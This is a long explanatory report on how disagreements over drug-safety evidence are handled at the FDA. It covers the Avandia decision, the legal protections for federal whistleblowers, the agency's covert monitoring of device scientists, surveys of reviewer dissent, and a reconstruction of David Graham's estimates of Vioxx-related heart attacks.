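The example is less damaging to the safety office's work than it looks, because the main mistake was about a benefit, not a harm. The Institute of Medicine points out that doctors choose treatments according to the benefit they expect, so patients who get a drug often differ from those who don't in ways that affect that benefit. Doctors cannot steer patients away from a harm that nobody suspects. The institute's committee cited a 2011 review by Golder and colleagues of 58 comparisons between trials and observational studies of harms. On average the two methods gave almost the same estimate, and in 64 percent of the comparisons they agreed on both the direction and the statistical significance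 of the effect.

That is encouraging, but an average does not show whether a particular study is right. Doctors may still favor a drug for frailer patients, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. Once a danger becomes known, bias can also make a drug look safer than it is, for example if doctors keep patients with heart disease off it.

Adverse event reports cannot show how often a product causes harm, but the FDA did not always discount them because of their weaknesses. In 2003 GAO reviewed reports of harm from ephedra, a stimulant sold as a dietary supplement. According to The Tan Sheet's *AERs Can Prove Causality* (2003), the FDA replied that it was "technically true" that such reports could not prove causation on their own, but said this did not reflect how scientists assessed them. The agency banned ephedra supplements the next year.

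Acting on weak evidence can also harm patients. They may stop taking a drug that helps them, or switch to one whose risks are less well understood, and they may not go back to the first drug even if the warning proves false.

### Avandia and the choice of standard

The two offices argued over these standards again in 2010, when the FDA had to decide whether to withdraw Avandia because of its suspected link to heart attacks. The evidence against the drug came mainly from observational studies and from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials. Endocrine Today (2010) reported that the advisory meeting that July focused on how much weight to give such evidence compared with a randomized trial.

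John Jenkins, still director of the new-drug office, wrote that the trials in the meta-analyses had not been designed to collect heart data rigorously. He thought the estimated risks fell "well short" of the level that had traditionally supported regulatory conclusions, "even in the face of nominal statistical significance". That standard was stricter than the one Graham had described in 2004.

Gerald Dal Pan, the head of the drug-safety office, objected to a rule of thumb that observational studies cannot establish a relative risk below 2. He accepted that differences between patients could produce a relative risk that small. But in a large study of Medicare patients, people taking Avandia closely resembled those taking its rival, Actos, and the observational estimates were similar to those from the meta-analyses. He argued that officials should look for bias in each study instead of assuming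 it.

A rule that excludes observational findings of relative risks below 2 would favor the new-drug office in most disputes about a modest increase in a common disease, because the safety office's studies could not qualify and there is usually no trial large enough to settle the question. The rule would have excluded the Kaiser study's estimate of 1.47 for lower doses of Vioxx. If consistent signals from imperfect studies are enough, the safety office is much more likely to win.

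Two physicians in the new-drug office who preferred trials still disagreed about one of them, RECORD. Thomas Marciniak reviewed its records, found what he considered biased handling of cases, and concluded that the trial could not offer any reassurance about heart risks. Ellis Unger found its data on deaths reassuring but its data on heart attacks "neither reassuring nor concerning". He was somewhat concerned that nearly all the additional heart attacks Marciniak had identified were in patients on Avandia.

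Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug center, "split the difference" between the two offices' opposing recommendations, according to the Pink Sheet's *Anatomy Of The Avandia Decision* (2010). She kept Avandia on the market but severely restricted its use. In a memo quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve*, she called the evidence of heart risk "not robust or consistent" but wrote that there were "multiple signals of concern" and nothing reliable to refute them. European regulators announced the same day that they were ordering the drug off the market, Perrone (2010) reported in *US restricts, EU bans controversial diabetes pill*.

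In 2013 the FDA lifted many of the restrictions on Avandia after a new review of the RECORD trial found no increase in heart attacks or deaths compared with standard diabetes drugs. The agency said the data did "not confirm the signal" from the 2007 meta-analysis, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). The Associated Press' *FDA overturns safety limits on diabetes drug* (2013) noted that the restrictions had already sharply reduced prescriptions.

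The later finding supported Jenkins's caution, but it does not show that Woodcock was wrong to restrict the drug in 2010. She had to act on the evidence available, and most patients could take Actos, which did not appear to carry the same heart risk. In 2011, however, the FDA warned that using Actos for more than a year might increase the risk of bladder cancer.

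## What protects an FDA employee who speaks out, and does it work?

An FDA reviewer who loses an internal argument about evidence can take it to a senator or a reporter. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which Congress strengthened in 2012, is the main protection against punishment for doing so. It covers most civilian federal employees, but not the staff of private companies such as drug makers or AI developers.

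### What counts as a protected disclosure

The Act protects only certain kinds of disclosure, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) describes. The employee must reasonably believe that the information shows one of the following:

- a violation of a law, rule or regulation
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety
- gross mismanagement, a gross waste of money, or an abuse of authority

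A belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the same essential facts could share it. The employee does not have to be right. A safety evaluator who warned that a drug was damaging patients' livers would keep her protection even if later studies found that it was not.

An FDA employee can take a safety concern to almost anyone, including a newspaper, unless a statute specifically forbids the disclosure or an executive order makes the information secret. The statutory exception matters at the FDA because reviewers work with companies' confidential files. Federal law makes it a crime to give the press trade secrets from those files, but the ban does not apply to disclosures to Congress, according to the Department of Health and Human Services inspector general's *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014). A reviewer with company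 data is therefore much safer writing to a congressional committee than to a reporter.

A federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the Act did not protect employees who complained of misconduct to the person responsible for it, because such a complaint was not a disclosure. Graham's complaint to his supervisors in September 2004 that they had ambushed him was therefore probably unprotected, although his Senate testimony was protected. The *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* extended protection to such complaints. It also covers disclosures that employees make as part of their normal duties, if they can show that an official acted in reprisal. This helps safety staff, whose job is to write about dangers. The First Amendment is less useful to them, because the Supreme Court has held that it does not protect what government employees write as part of their official duties.

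### When a scientific disagreement falls outside the law

The 2012 amendment does not protect communications about policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretion, unless the employee reasonably believes the communication reveals one of the listed wrongs. Approving a drug and choosing a warning both require discretion, so a reviewer who complains only that a manager misjudged the evidence has a weak claim to protection.

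Ruth Etzel, a pediatrician who ran the children's health office at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), lost a case on this point. In October 2018, while on agency-imposed leave, she said on television that the government did not intend to seriously reduce children's exposure to lead. The EPA later rated her work unsatisfactory, cut her pay by 10 percent and moved her to a lower-ranking job. Judge Stark (2024), in *Etzel v. EPA*, upheld a ruling against her. The court considered her statements a general criticism of the agency's priorities, although nobody disputed that lead harms children.

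The court relied on two examples from a 1978 Senate report, in which the law would protect a nuclear engineer who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an EPA employee who complains that the agency does too little for the environment. Graham's warning about high-dose Vioxx resembles the engineer's allegation because it specified a product, a harm and the people at risk. His argument that the FDA's structure made another failure like Vioxx likely is closer to the EPA employee's complaint. Johann-Liang's recommendation on Avandia would be harder to classify because it concerned a specific danger, but the label already mentioned that danger.

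In 2012, Congress added a provision protecting scientists who report that their managers distort or suppress research. It applies only if the scientist reasonably believes that the censorship breaks the law or will cause one of the other listed wrongs, such as a danger to the public.

Some agencies also have their own scientific integrity policies, according to the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Federal Scientist Whistleblowing Fact Sheet*. These policies can protect disagreement itself. When an EPA scientist complained of retaliation, the agency's inspector general considered "differing scientific opinions" under the EPA's policy and examined whistleblowing separately (EPA OIG, 2025). In a companion case, the inspector general found that a manager had withheld a scientist's promotion soon enough after the scientist expressed such opinions that a reasonable person could connect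 the two (EPA OIG, 2025).

### Proving retaliation

Suppose managers transfer the safety evaluator two months after she writes to a congressional committee about the liver drug. The Act forbids them to take a "personnel action" because of her disclosure. That term covers transfers, dismissals, poor performance ratings, decisions on pay and promotion, and any other significant change in duties or working conditions.

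An FDA employee who is transferred after writing a letter raising concerns must show that the letter more likely than not contributed to the transfer. Showing that the manager knew about the letter and acted soon afterward can be enough. The FDA must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have transferred her anyway. The strength of its reasons matters, as do the managers' motives and how they treated similar employees who had not blown the whistle.

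An agency can win a whistleblower case even if its managers had a motive to retaliate. In June 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's firing of a whistleblower because there was evidence that she had been "disrespectful, disruptive and discourteous" to colleagues (Kim, 2025, *Fed. Circ. Backs EPA's Firing Of 'Disruptive' Whistleblower*). That defense could be a serious obstacle for FDA dissenters such as Moulton and Gueriguian, whose manner had drawn complaints.

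The evaluator would take her complaint to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an independent agency that investigates retaliation. OSC has 240 days to decide whether there are reasonable grounds to believe her. Meanwhile, it can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board, which judges such cases, to suspend the transfer for 45 days. If OSC finds retaliation, it reports to the Board and the FDA, and if the FDA does not correct the problem, OSC can ask the Board to order the FDA to do so. The Board can restore her to her job, award back pay and damages, and discipline the managers responsible.

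If the Office of Special Counsel closes an employee's case, or doesn't commit to pursuing it within 120 days, she can take it to the Merit Systems Protection Board herself. A fired employee can usually appeal to the Board directly. After the Board, the case can go to a federal appeals court, and one such court called the whole process a "procedural obstacle course".

OSC also receives disclosures about dangers and wrongdoing. If it finds a substantial likelihood that a disclosure is correct, it can require the head of the agency to investigate and report back. The agency therefore investigates itself, but OSC reviews the report and sends it to the president and Congress.

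### The device reviewers

The FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health reviews medical devices and is separate from the drug center. In 2007 some of its scientists began to complain that managers were approving unsafe devices for detecting breast and colon cancer and had pressed them to change their reviews. Their complaints concerned 510(k), a fast route to market that requires a company to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

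The scientists wrote to Representative John Dingell in October 2008, and in January 2009 nine FDA employees signed a letter to President-elect Barack Obama's transition team. Days later *The New York Times* described internal FDA documents about a device for reading mammograms, and the device's maker complained of a leak. In March 2010 the newspaper reported that managers had tried to approve General Electric's CT scanners for colon cancer screening despite objections from agency scientists worried about radiation. The article quoted Robert Smith, a medical officer at the center. The next month General Electric's lawyers asked the FDA to investigate.

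Jeffrey Shuren, the center's director, asked his executive officer how they could find the source. He later told congressional investigators that the FDA's internal affairs office would normally have handled such a case, but he understood that the commissioner had told the office to stay out of cases involving employees who had made allegations against the agency. Grassley had objected to the office's investigations of whistleblowers. The commissioner's instruction, which was meant to protect whistleblowers, therefore seems to have left this inquiry to managers and computer staff with no training in investigations. Shuren said the FDA's chief information officer had authorized the monitoring, but she said she had taken the center's request as the authorization.

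On April 22, 2010, a contractor installed a program on Smith's work laptop that took a screenshot every few seconds and recorded every keystroke. Another program copied his hard drive and any personal thumb drives he plugged in. The contractors searched for "colonography", for the code numbers of device applications, and for signs that Smith was secretly writing colleagues' reports. By the end of June the FDA was monitoring four more scientists.

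The monitoring captured messages to members of Congress, OSC, reporters and the scientists' lawyers, including messages in private email accounts. It also captured drafts of whistleblower complaints with notes in the margins. An interim report by the contractors listed "primary", "secondary" and "ancillary" subjects, and the ancillary subjects included a member of Congress. In May 2012 a company working for the FDA's parent department put about 80,000 pages of the material on a public website, where they stayed for six days.

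### What the official reviews found

In May 2010, the FDA asked the department's inspector general to investigate the leak. He declined because there was no evidence of a crime and the whistleblower law might apply. After the FDA sent him material from the monitoring, his office opened a case, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute.

When HHS OIG later reviewed the monitoring, it concluded that the center had good reason to suspect a leak. A notice at every login had warned staff that they had no right to privacy on the network. OIG found no evidence that anyone had set out to capture messages to Congress or had looked at the recorded keystrokes. The software captured the messages to Congress because it recorded everything on the screen. But the FDA had no policy on such monitoring, and there was no evidence that it had consulted a lawyer or considered another method before starting.

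Congressional staff working for Grassley and Representative Darrell Issa were harsher in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014). They concluded that the monitoring was unlawful to the extent that it covered communications with Congress and OSC. They also asked why the FDA had recorded the scientists' later activity if it wanted to find the source of an earlier leak. The contractors had told the inspector general that they generally could not reconstruct messages already sent from private accounts. That explains why the FDA chose software that recorded new activity, but this software was unlikely to identify the source of the earlier leak.

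The congressional staff said the FDA never identified who had given documents to the newspapers. The center concluded that an employee had emailed companies' confidential information outside the agency, and it apologized to the companies. But those emails dated from July or August 2010, months after the articles.

Neither review determined whether the devices were dangerous. The congressional staff took no position because the law protects disclosures made in good faith even if they prove unfounded.

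### How the scientists' claims ended

Four of the five monitored scientists lost their posts. The FDA put Smith on leave in July 2010 and let his appointment expire that month. It did not renew a second scientist's appointment in November. In December it told a third that it would dismiss her for releasing information, though it rehired her temporarily in 2012. The fourth, an officer in the Public Health Service, lost his commission in October 2011. The fifth kept their job.

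The inspector general examined the reviewers' complaints twice in 2010 and found "no evidence of retaliation", according to Fox News' *Republicans blast FDA for secretly monitoring emails of whistleblowers*. But six current and former FDA scientists sued the agency, and in early 2012 they also filed complaints with OSC, which widened its existing investigation.

Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the lawsuit, *Hardy v. Hamburg*, in September 2014. He called the allegations "troubling" if true but ruled that he had no power to hear the case, largely because the scientists had to take their claims through OSC and the Board first. By then, their complaints to OSC had been open for more than two and a half years. No decision on them appears to be public.

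The reviewers may have affected the center more than their own careers. According to *Lawsuit Against FDA Whistleblowers Dismissed*, an article in the trade publication MD+DI, their claims led to the departure of Shuren's predecessor.

### The forms retaliation took

Managers denied that many of the measures against FDA critics were punishment. The Act would not have covered some of these measures even if the employee could prove they were meant as punishment.

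| Measure | Examples | Is it a personnel action under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Reassignment or loss of duties | Managers moved Nestor out of the division for heart drugs and took Gueriguian off Rezulin | Yes, if the change is significant |
| Reprimand | Johann-Liang's superiors reprimanded her over the Avandia warning | Yes, if it is disciplinary |
| Loss of job | Four monitored device scientists lost their posts | Yes, for employees whom the Act covers |
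| Leak inquiry | Agents questioned Mosholder, and the FDA investigated Misbin | Usually not by itself |
| Blocked publication or presentation | Managers delayed clearance of Graham's paper and took away Mosholder's speaking slot | Not on the list, though an employee could argue that it changed his duties |
| Attack on reputation | Galson called Graham's work "junk science", and anonymous callers accused him of misconduct | Not on the list |

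An appeals court ruled in 2020 that an investigation is not a personnel action, although another court has since made an exception for extreme circumstances. An employee who proves a different act of retaliation can recover the costs of an investigation that was part of it. In 2014, before the appeals court's ruling, HHS OIG thought the Act's definition of a personnel action was broad enough to cover singling out an employee for computer surveillance.

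Graham and Mosholder kept their jobs, and most of what they complained about falls in the last three rows. The Act would have given them little protection, even with the 2012 amendment.

### Congress, lawyers and the press

Outside allies helped these two men more than the formal process did. Grassley's letters to the FDA about the Mosholder leak inquiry and Graham's job may not have been decisive, but they made it politically riskier to punish either man.

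Congress can use the law as well as publicity to protect employees who speak out. A 1912 law guarantees federal employees the right to communicate with Congress, and annual spending laws bar the government from paying any official who stops them. The executive branch has long maintained that it can control what its staff disclose to Congress, and the courts have been reluctant to settle the question.

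A congressional committee cannot give a scientist her job back, and it chooses which cases to pursue. It may also struggle to get information. Issa and Grassley's staff reviewed some 70,000 documents on the device case but said the FDA had used the scientists' lawsuit as an excuse to withhold others. Their report appeared more than three years after Smith lost his job.

Advocacy lawyers helped scientists reach these allies and tested the scientists' claims. The Government Accountability Project, for example, tested Graham's. Lawyers from the National Whistleblowers Center represented the device scientists. Smith, also a licensed attorney, advised colleagues on their complaint to OSC. Journals also helped, since Graham's work was harder to dismiss as a private grievance after *The Lancet* had accepted his study.

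Reporters could make a dispute public quickly, as the *San Francisco Chronicle* did when it revealed that Mosholder would not present his analysis. Publicity could also expose the source. The center chose Smith for monitoring partly because *The New York Times* had quoted him.

### How often whistleblowers win

Official surveys in the early 1980s, before the Act, found that 70 percent of federal employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it. The share who stayed silent for fear of reprisal rose from 20 percent in 1980 to 37 percent in 1983.

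Employees who went to court under the Whistleblower Protection Act rarely won. The Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, counted three victories in more than 200 decisions between 1994 and 2012 by the appeals court that heard nearly all such cases. A Senate committee also criticized the court for reading the law too narrowly, and in 2012 Congress let whistleblowers appeal to other courts. Court decisions understate how often a complaint leads to some relief, because the Office of Special Counsel typically obtains remedies by negotiation.

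### The position since 2025

Both bodies have become less independent of the president. In February 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger, the head of OSC, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Dellinger sued, but an appeals court allowed his removal on March 5, and he dropped the case the next day (Craig, 2025, *Hampton Dellinger Drops Lawsuit Over White House Termination*). He warned that his replacement would be "totally beholden to the president", according to Bloomberg Government's *Whistleblower Chief Trump Fired Ends Fight After Court Loss*.

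OSC has continued to handle disclosures, including one that Newhouse (2026) reported on in August in *Federal disability employment program faced widespread compliance problems, whistleblower investigation finds*. But a case about a jobs program for people with disabilities does little to test whether the office would confront the White House.

Trump also dismissed a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board. From April to October 2025 the Board lacked the two members it needs to rule on appeals. Its administrative judges kept hearing cases, but a whistleblower who wanted the Board to review a judge's decision had to wait.

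Some employees could lose whistleblower protection altogether if their civil-service status changes. In January 2025 Trump ordered the creation of Schedule Policy/Career, a category that makes career staff who influence policy easier to dismiss. The government estimated that the category would cover about 50,000 positions and issued the final rule in February 2026. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover positions that are exempt from ordinary hiring rules because they involve making or advocating policy. At the FDA, senior officials who decide on approvals seem more likely to be placed in the new category than safety evaluators who only give advice.

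Job insecurity may discourage dissent even among staff who keep their legal protection. In 2026 some employees feared that a new performance assessment in the FDA's parent department would lead to more layoffs, according to *This Week at FDA*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. An employee who loses her job in a mass layoff may find it hard to show that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal.

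George Tidmarsh's lawsuit over his departure from the FDA does not appear to rest on whistleblower law. He resigned as director of the drug center in 2025 amid allegations that he had solicited a bribe and misused his office. In the suit, filed in October 2026, he says that others defamed him and that a senior FDA colleague solicited the allegations, according to BioCentury's *Former CDER Director Tidmarsh says Prasad orchestrated ouster*.

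A case at the National Institutes of Health, which is in the same department as the FDA, is closer to those of Graham and Mosholder. Jenna Norton helped write an open letter in 2025 protesting the politicization of research at federal agencies. She returned to work in May 2026 after filing a whistleblower complaint, her lawyers at Katz Banks Kumin said in *One Year Later, Reinstated NIH Whistleblower Dr. Jenna Norton Is Still Waiting* (2026). OSC had still not resolved the complaint in mid-November.

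## How common is internal disagreement, and how often were the dissenters right?

Few disputes at the FDA reach a senator, a reporter or the Office of Special Counsel, but more are recorded in the agency's files. The FDA must publish its scientists' reviews of a new drug, and any assessments by their managers, within 30 days of approving it, so outsiders can count how often the scientists and managers disagreed.

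### Disagreements in the approval files

In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval*, MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020) examined the files of 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. They recorded a disagreement when reviewers or managers differed over whether to approve a drug, which patients should receive it, or the conditions of approval, such as warnings and follow-up studies. One author read the summaries and medical reviews, searched the rest of each file by keyword, and discussed uncertain cases with colleagues.

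Forty-two of the files, or 24 percent, contained at least one disagreement. The most common subject was the conditions of approval, disputed in 35 files. Twenty of those disputes were about safety warnings, follow-up studies or programs to manage a drug's risks, and the other 15 were about matters such as the wording of the label. In 12 files someone opposed approval, and in 10 the dispute was about which patients the drug was for.

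Most of the disagreements were between different disciplines or between reviewers and managers. Safety reviewers accounted for only 12 of the 155 positions that the researchers recorded. They were the party opposing approval in only one case, compared with five for medical reviewers and three for statisticians. Safety reviewers' small share fits their office's small role before a drug goes on sale. It also shows that Graham's kind of dispute, in which safety staff challenge a drug already on the market, is mostly missing from these files.

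In *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (2023), Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues followed the same 174 drugs after approval, counting new or stronger label warnings, FDA safety announcements and withdrawals for safety reasons. If managers often overruled reviewers who were right about a danger, the disputed drugs should have had more of these safety actions than the others.

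The FDA took at least one later safety action on 38.1 percent of the disputed drugs, compared with 62.1 percent of the others. The ratio is 0.61, with a plausible range of 0.41 to 0.92, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size could be small. The disputed drugs were also more likely to carry a boxed warning from the start (47.7 percent against 31.1 percent), although that difference was only borderline significant.

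Eadie and colleagues suggest that disagreement may lead the FDA to take precautions before approval, which leaves less to correct afterward. The earlier study offers some support, because the FDA required a follow-up study or a risk program for 11 of the 12 drugs whose approval someone had opposed. But there are other explanations. A drug that already has a boxed warning has less room for a stronger warning, and doctors may prescribe it to fewer people, so fewer harms come to light. Some of the objections may simply have been wrong. The comparison also counts a dispute over the wording of a label the same as a dispute over whether the drug should be on sale.

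Files of approved drugs leave out every application the FDA turned down, including those in which a skeptical reviewer won. They also leave out what reviewers said in meetings but never wrote down, and what they decided not to say. MacGregor and colleagues also worried that future studies would have fewer recorded disagreements to count, because the FDA was starting to publish a single integrated review of each drug instead of separate reviews by each discipline and by managers.

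HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA’s Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003) found fewer disputes in an earlier period. It covered the files of all 15 drugs with new active substances that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2001 and found one documented disagreement. Reviewers may have become more willing to put objections in writing by the 2010s, but the sample is too small to say. Even if a quarter of all files contained a dispute, about one in twelve samples of 15 files would contain one or none.

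### What staff told surveyors

The same inspector general also surveyed the drug center's reviewers about whether they felt free to object. Her office invited all of them, an estimated 846 people, to complete an anonymous online survey, and 401, or 47 percent, responded. Eighteen percent of respondents said they had felt pressure to approve a drug or recommend its approval despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. Twenty-one percent said the work environment allowed differing scientific opinions to a small extent or not at all. The drug center's own survey of a random sample of reviewers in September 2000 had a higher response rate, 72 percent, and a third of respondents said they were not comfortable expressing differing opinions.

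Most reviewers nevertheless trusted the FDA's decisions. In the inspector general's survey, 64 percent were confident in its decisions about the safety of new drugs and 78 percent in its decisions about whether the drugs worked. The inspector general attributed reviewers' reluctance to object mainly to deadlines, since a dispute could slow a review.

Her published report did not include the survey's worst result for the safety system. The *FDA Scientist Survey Summary* from PEER, a group that supports dissenting public employees, shows that 66 percent of respondents lacked confidence that the FDA adequately monitored drugs already on sale. Only 12 of the 401 respondents worked in that monitoring, so these doubts came mostly from people in other jobs. Thirty-eight percent of respondents thought the FDA had adequate procedures for resolving scientific disagreements to a small extent or not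 at all.

In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists and PEER surveyed scientists throughout the FDA, sending 5,918 questionnaires and receiving 997 replies (17 percent). According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, 40 percent of respondents said they could not raise public health concerns publicly without fear of retaliation, and 36 percent said they could not do so even inside the agency. Eighty-one percent thought the public would be better served if the FDA's postmarket safety systems had more independence and authority.

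An FDA spokeswoman called the survey "highly unscientific" and said it contained leading questions, according to *1073 scientists at FDA tell of outside pressures* (2006), a news story reposted by GMWatch. She was right about some of the wording. One question asked whether anyone had told the scientist, for nonscientific reasons, to "inappropriately exclude or alter" information, so the question itself described the request as improper. Press reports and the organization's summary gave different results for this question, 15 and 18 percent. A later document from the Union of Concerned Scientists gave the number as 145 scientists, or 15 percent of everyone who replied. The higher figure probably leaves out people who skipped the question.

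Scientists with a grievance may have been more likely to reply to either survey, and frightened ones less likely. If nobody who failed to reply had a complaint, the inspector general's 18 percent would fall to about 8.5 percent of all reviewers, or 72 people, and the 145 scientists would be 2.5 percent of those who received the 2006 questionnaire. The true shares are probably higher, but the surveys cannot show by how much.

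The drug center's results are more convincing because two surveys with very different response rates produced nearly the same figures. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS Food and Drug Administration Scientists’ Survey* (2019), a fact sheet on the 2006 results, reports that 19 percent felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations and that 66 percent were "not at all or only somewhat confident" in the monitoring of drugs on sale. The second figure sounds worse than it is because it includes people who were somewhat confident.

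Later surveys had too few replies to show a trend. In 2018, only 354 of 9,378 FDA scientists responded, or 3.8 percent. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) reported that 36 percent of respondents thought business interests hindered science-based decisions. But 65 percent said their direct supervisors consistently supported scientists who took defensible positions that might be politically contentious, and about two thirds said the agency followed its scientific integrity policy.

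A 2022 survey of six agencies, including the FDA, also had a response rate below 4 percent. Whitehouse, PEER's director, criticized the survey in *Scientific Integrity Is Not a Popularity Contest*, partly because the Union of Concerned Scientists had sent it to government email addresses, where nervous employees might not want to answer. A quarter of the FDA scientists who replied said someone had asked or told them to leave out politically contentious words.

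The newest figures cover the whole federal government, and the published summary gives no separate figure for the FDA. The Trump administration canceled the official annual survey of federal employees in August 2025, so the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service, ran its own that November and December. Only 22.5 percent of the 11,083 respondents were confident that they could report a suspected violation of the law without retribution. The results are not comparable with those of the official survey, and they concern reporting lawbreaking rather than disagreeing about a drug.

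### How many heart attacks did Vioxx cause?

Surveys can show that scientists felt pressure, but not whether their scientific objections were correct. For Graham, the most important test is his estimate that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 139,000 excess cases of heart attack and sudden cardiac death. Nobody can count such cases directly, because a heart attack caused by Vioxx looks like any other. Epidemiologists estimate them instead:

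excess cases = years of use × baseline rate × (relative risk − 1)

"Years of use" is the total time that all patients spent on the drug, and the baseline rate is how often similar people have heart attacks without it. The formula subtracts one because the baseline cases would have happened anyway. If 8 in 1,000 people have a heart attack each year without the drug and the drug doubles that rate, 16 in 1,000 will have one while taking it, and 8 of those are excess cases.

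*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005), the published version of the Kaiser study, gives the main inputs for the estimate. US pharmacies dispensed 106.7 million Vioxx prescriptions between 1999 and September 2004, 17.6 percent of them for high doses. If the average prescription lasted 25 days, patients spent a total of 1.286 million years on high doses and 6.022 million on lower ones. Graham took his relative risks from Merck's trials, using about 5 for high doses from VIGOR and about 2 for lower doses from APPROVe. His baseline rates, from other studies of people taking painkillers, ranged from 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year.

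At the lower baseline, high doses account for 1,286,000 × 0.0079 × 4, or about 40,600 cases, and lower doses account for 6,022,000 × 0.0079 × 1, or about 47,600. The total is about 88,000 cases at the lower baseline and about 138,000 at the higher one, which almost exactly matches Graham's range.

His own study had produced a much smaller number. In his report to the FDA, he estimated that Vioxx might have contributed to 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths between 1999 and 2003, according to PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004), a digest of press reports. That estimate covered fewer prescriptions (92.8 million) and, more importantly, used the Kaiser study's lower relative risks, 3.7 for high doses and 1.5 for lower ones. Because the formula subtracts one from the relative risk, a relative risk of 1.5 yields half as many excess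 cases as one of 2. With the same mix of doses, these two differences cut the estimate roughly in half. The rest of the gap implies that he used a baseline of about 5 heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year, well below the rates in the larger estimate.

The Kaiser study also compared Vioxx with Celebrex, so it measured the cases patients would have avoided by taking Celebrex instead. If Celebrex raises the risk of heart attacks, the total harm from Vioxx was greater than it measured. Graham called the smaller estimate "extremely conservative" and told the senators that the trials gave a more realistic one, since the FDA always said that trials provided the best data.

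But the two trials gave him limited evidence. VIGOR's relative risk of 5 came from only 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, so the usual calculation gives a plausible range of about 1.7 to 15. If naproxen protects the heart even slightly, the comparison also exaggerates the danger of Vioxx. APPROVe tested 25 milligrams a day for up to three years, whereas many ordinary patients took half that dose or stopped after a few weeks. The baseline rates were also high for the population as a whole. Among the Kaiser patients, the rate was about 3.5 per 1,000 a year.

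In 2009 Joseph Ross and colleagues combined 30 trials that compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 20,000 people. Patients on Vioxx were 43% more likely to die or have a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event. In 2013 the Coxib and traditional NSAID Trialists' Collaboration analyzed hundreds of trials of anti-inflammatory painkillers. Compared with a placebo, drugs of the same type as Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and death from heart disease by 76%. These drugs included Celebrex, so the figure is not specific to Vioxx.

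The table applies each set of relative risks to the same 7.3 million years of use. The columns show the baseline number of heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year.

| Source of the relative risk | 3.5 per 1,000 | 7.9 per 1,000 | 12.4 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR and APPROVe (5 and 2) | 39,000 | 88,000 | 138,000 |
| Kaiser study (3.7 and 1.5) | 23,000 | 51,000 | 80,000 |
| Pooled trials of similar drugs (1.76) | 19,000 | 44,000 | 69,000 |
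| Pooled trials of Vioxx (1.43) | 11,000 | 25,000 | 39,000 |

The bottom row is rough, because it applies a result for all clots and deaths to heart attacks alone. Even so, every estimate in the table exceeds 10,000. Graham's reason for starting the study, that a modest increase in risk could harm tens of thousands of people, is well supported. His statement to the Senate that the FDA's failure had harmed more than 100,000 Americans is less well supported, because it requires both the highest relative risks and the highest baseline.

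The 2013 analysis also makes it harder to assign blame, because diclofenac, an older painkiller that many patients might have taken instead, raised the risk of heart attacks about as much as the newer drugs did. Moving everyone from Vioxx to diclofenac might therefore have prevented far fewer heart attacks than the table suggests, though naproxen did not appear to raise the risk.

The evidence better supported Graham on timing. Ross and his colleagues found that by June 2001, more than three years before Merck withdrew the drug, the pooled trials already showed a 35 percent increase in clots and deaths, a result of borderline statistical significance. Merck held much of this evidence, and no single trial made the danger at ordinary doses obvious.

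### The five drugs he named

At the hearing, Graham also named five drugs he thought needed urgent scrutiny. Their histories over the next two decades are a better test of his judgment than Vioxx, which Merck had already withdrawn when he testified.

| Drug | Graham's main concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Accutane (acne) | Birth defects | Strict controls from 2006; the brand left the US market in 2009, but generic versions remain |
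| Bextra (arthritis) | Heart attacks and strokes | Pfizer withdrew it in 2005 |
| Crestor (high cholesterol) | Kidney and muscle damage | Still on sale and widely prescribed |
| Meridia (obesity) | Effects on the heart and blood pressure, for little benefit | Abbott withdrew it in 2010 |
| Serevent (asthma) | Deaths from asthma | Still on sale with a boxed warning; since 2010 the FDA has advised against using it alone for asthma |

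The evidence on Bextra and Meridia supports Graham most clearly. In a trial of Bextra and a related injection after heart surgery, 2 percent of patients on the drugs had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 0.5 percent on a placebo. The FDA also cited severe skin reactions when it asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra. Curt Furberg of Wake Forest University shared Graham's worry about the drug's effect on the heart, and had said publicly that his own research showed Bextra was no different from Vioxx. In November 2004 the FDA asked Furberg to leave the advisory committee that would consider these drugs, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *FDA's Drug Safety System Fails to Protect Public* (2004). The agency said this was standard for a scientist with such a stake in the outcome.

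Meridia's maker tested it in about 9,800 older, overweight patients with heart disease, diabetes or both. Over several years, 11.4 percent of those on the drug had a heart attack, stroke, cardiac arrest or death from cardiovascular disease, compared with 10 percent on a placebo. The label already warned doctors not to give Meridia to patients with heart disease, so many people in the trial were patients who should not get it in ordinary practice. But the drug produced little weight loss, so even a small risk was hard to justify.

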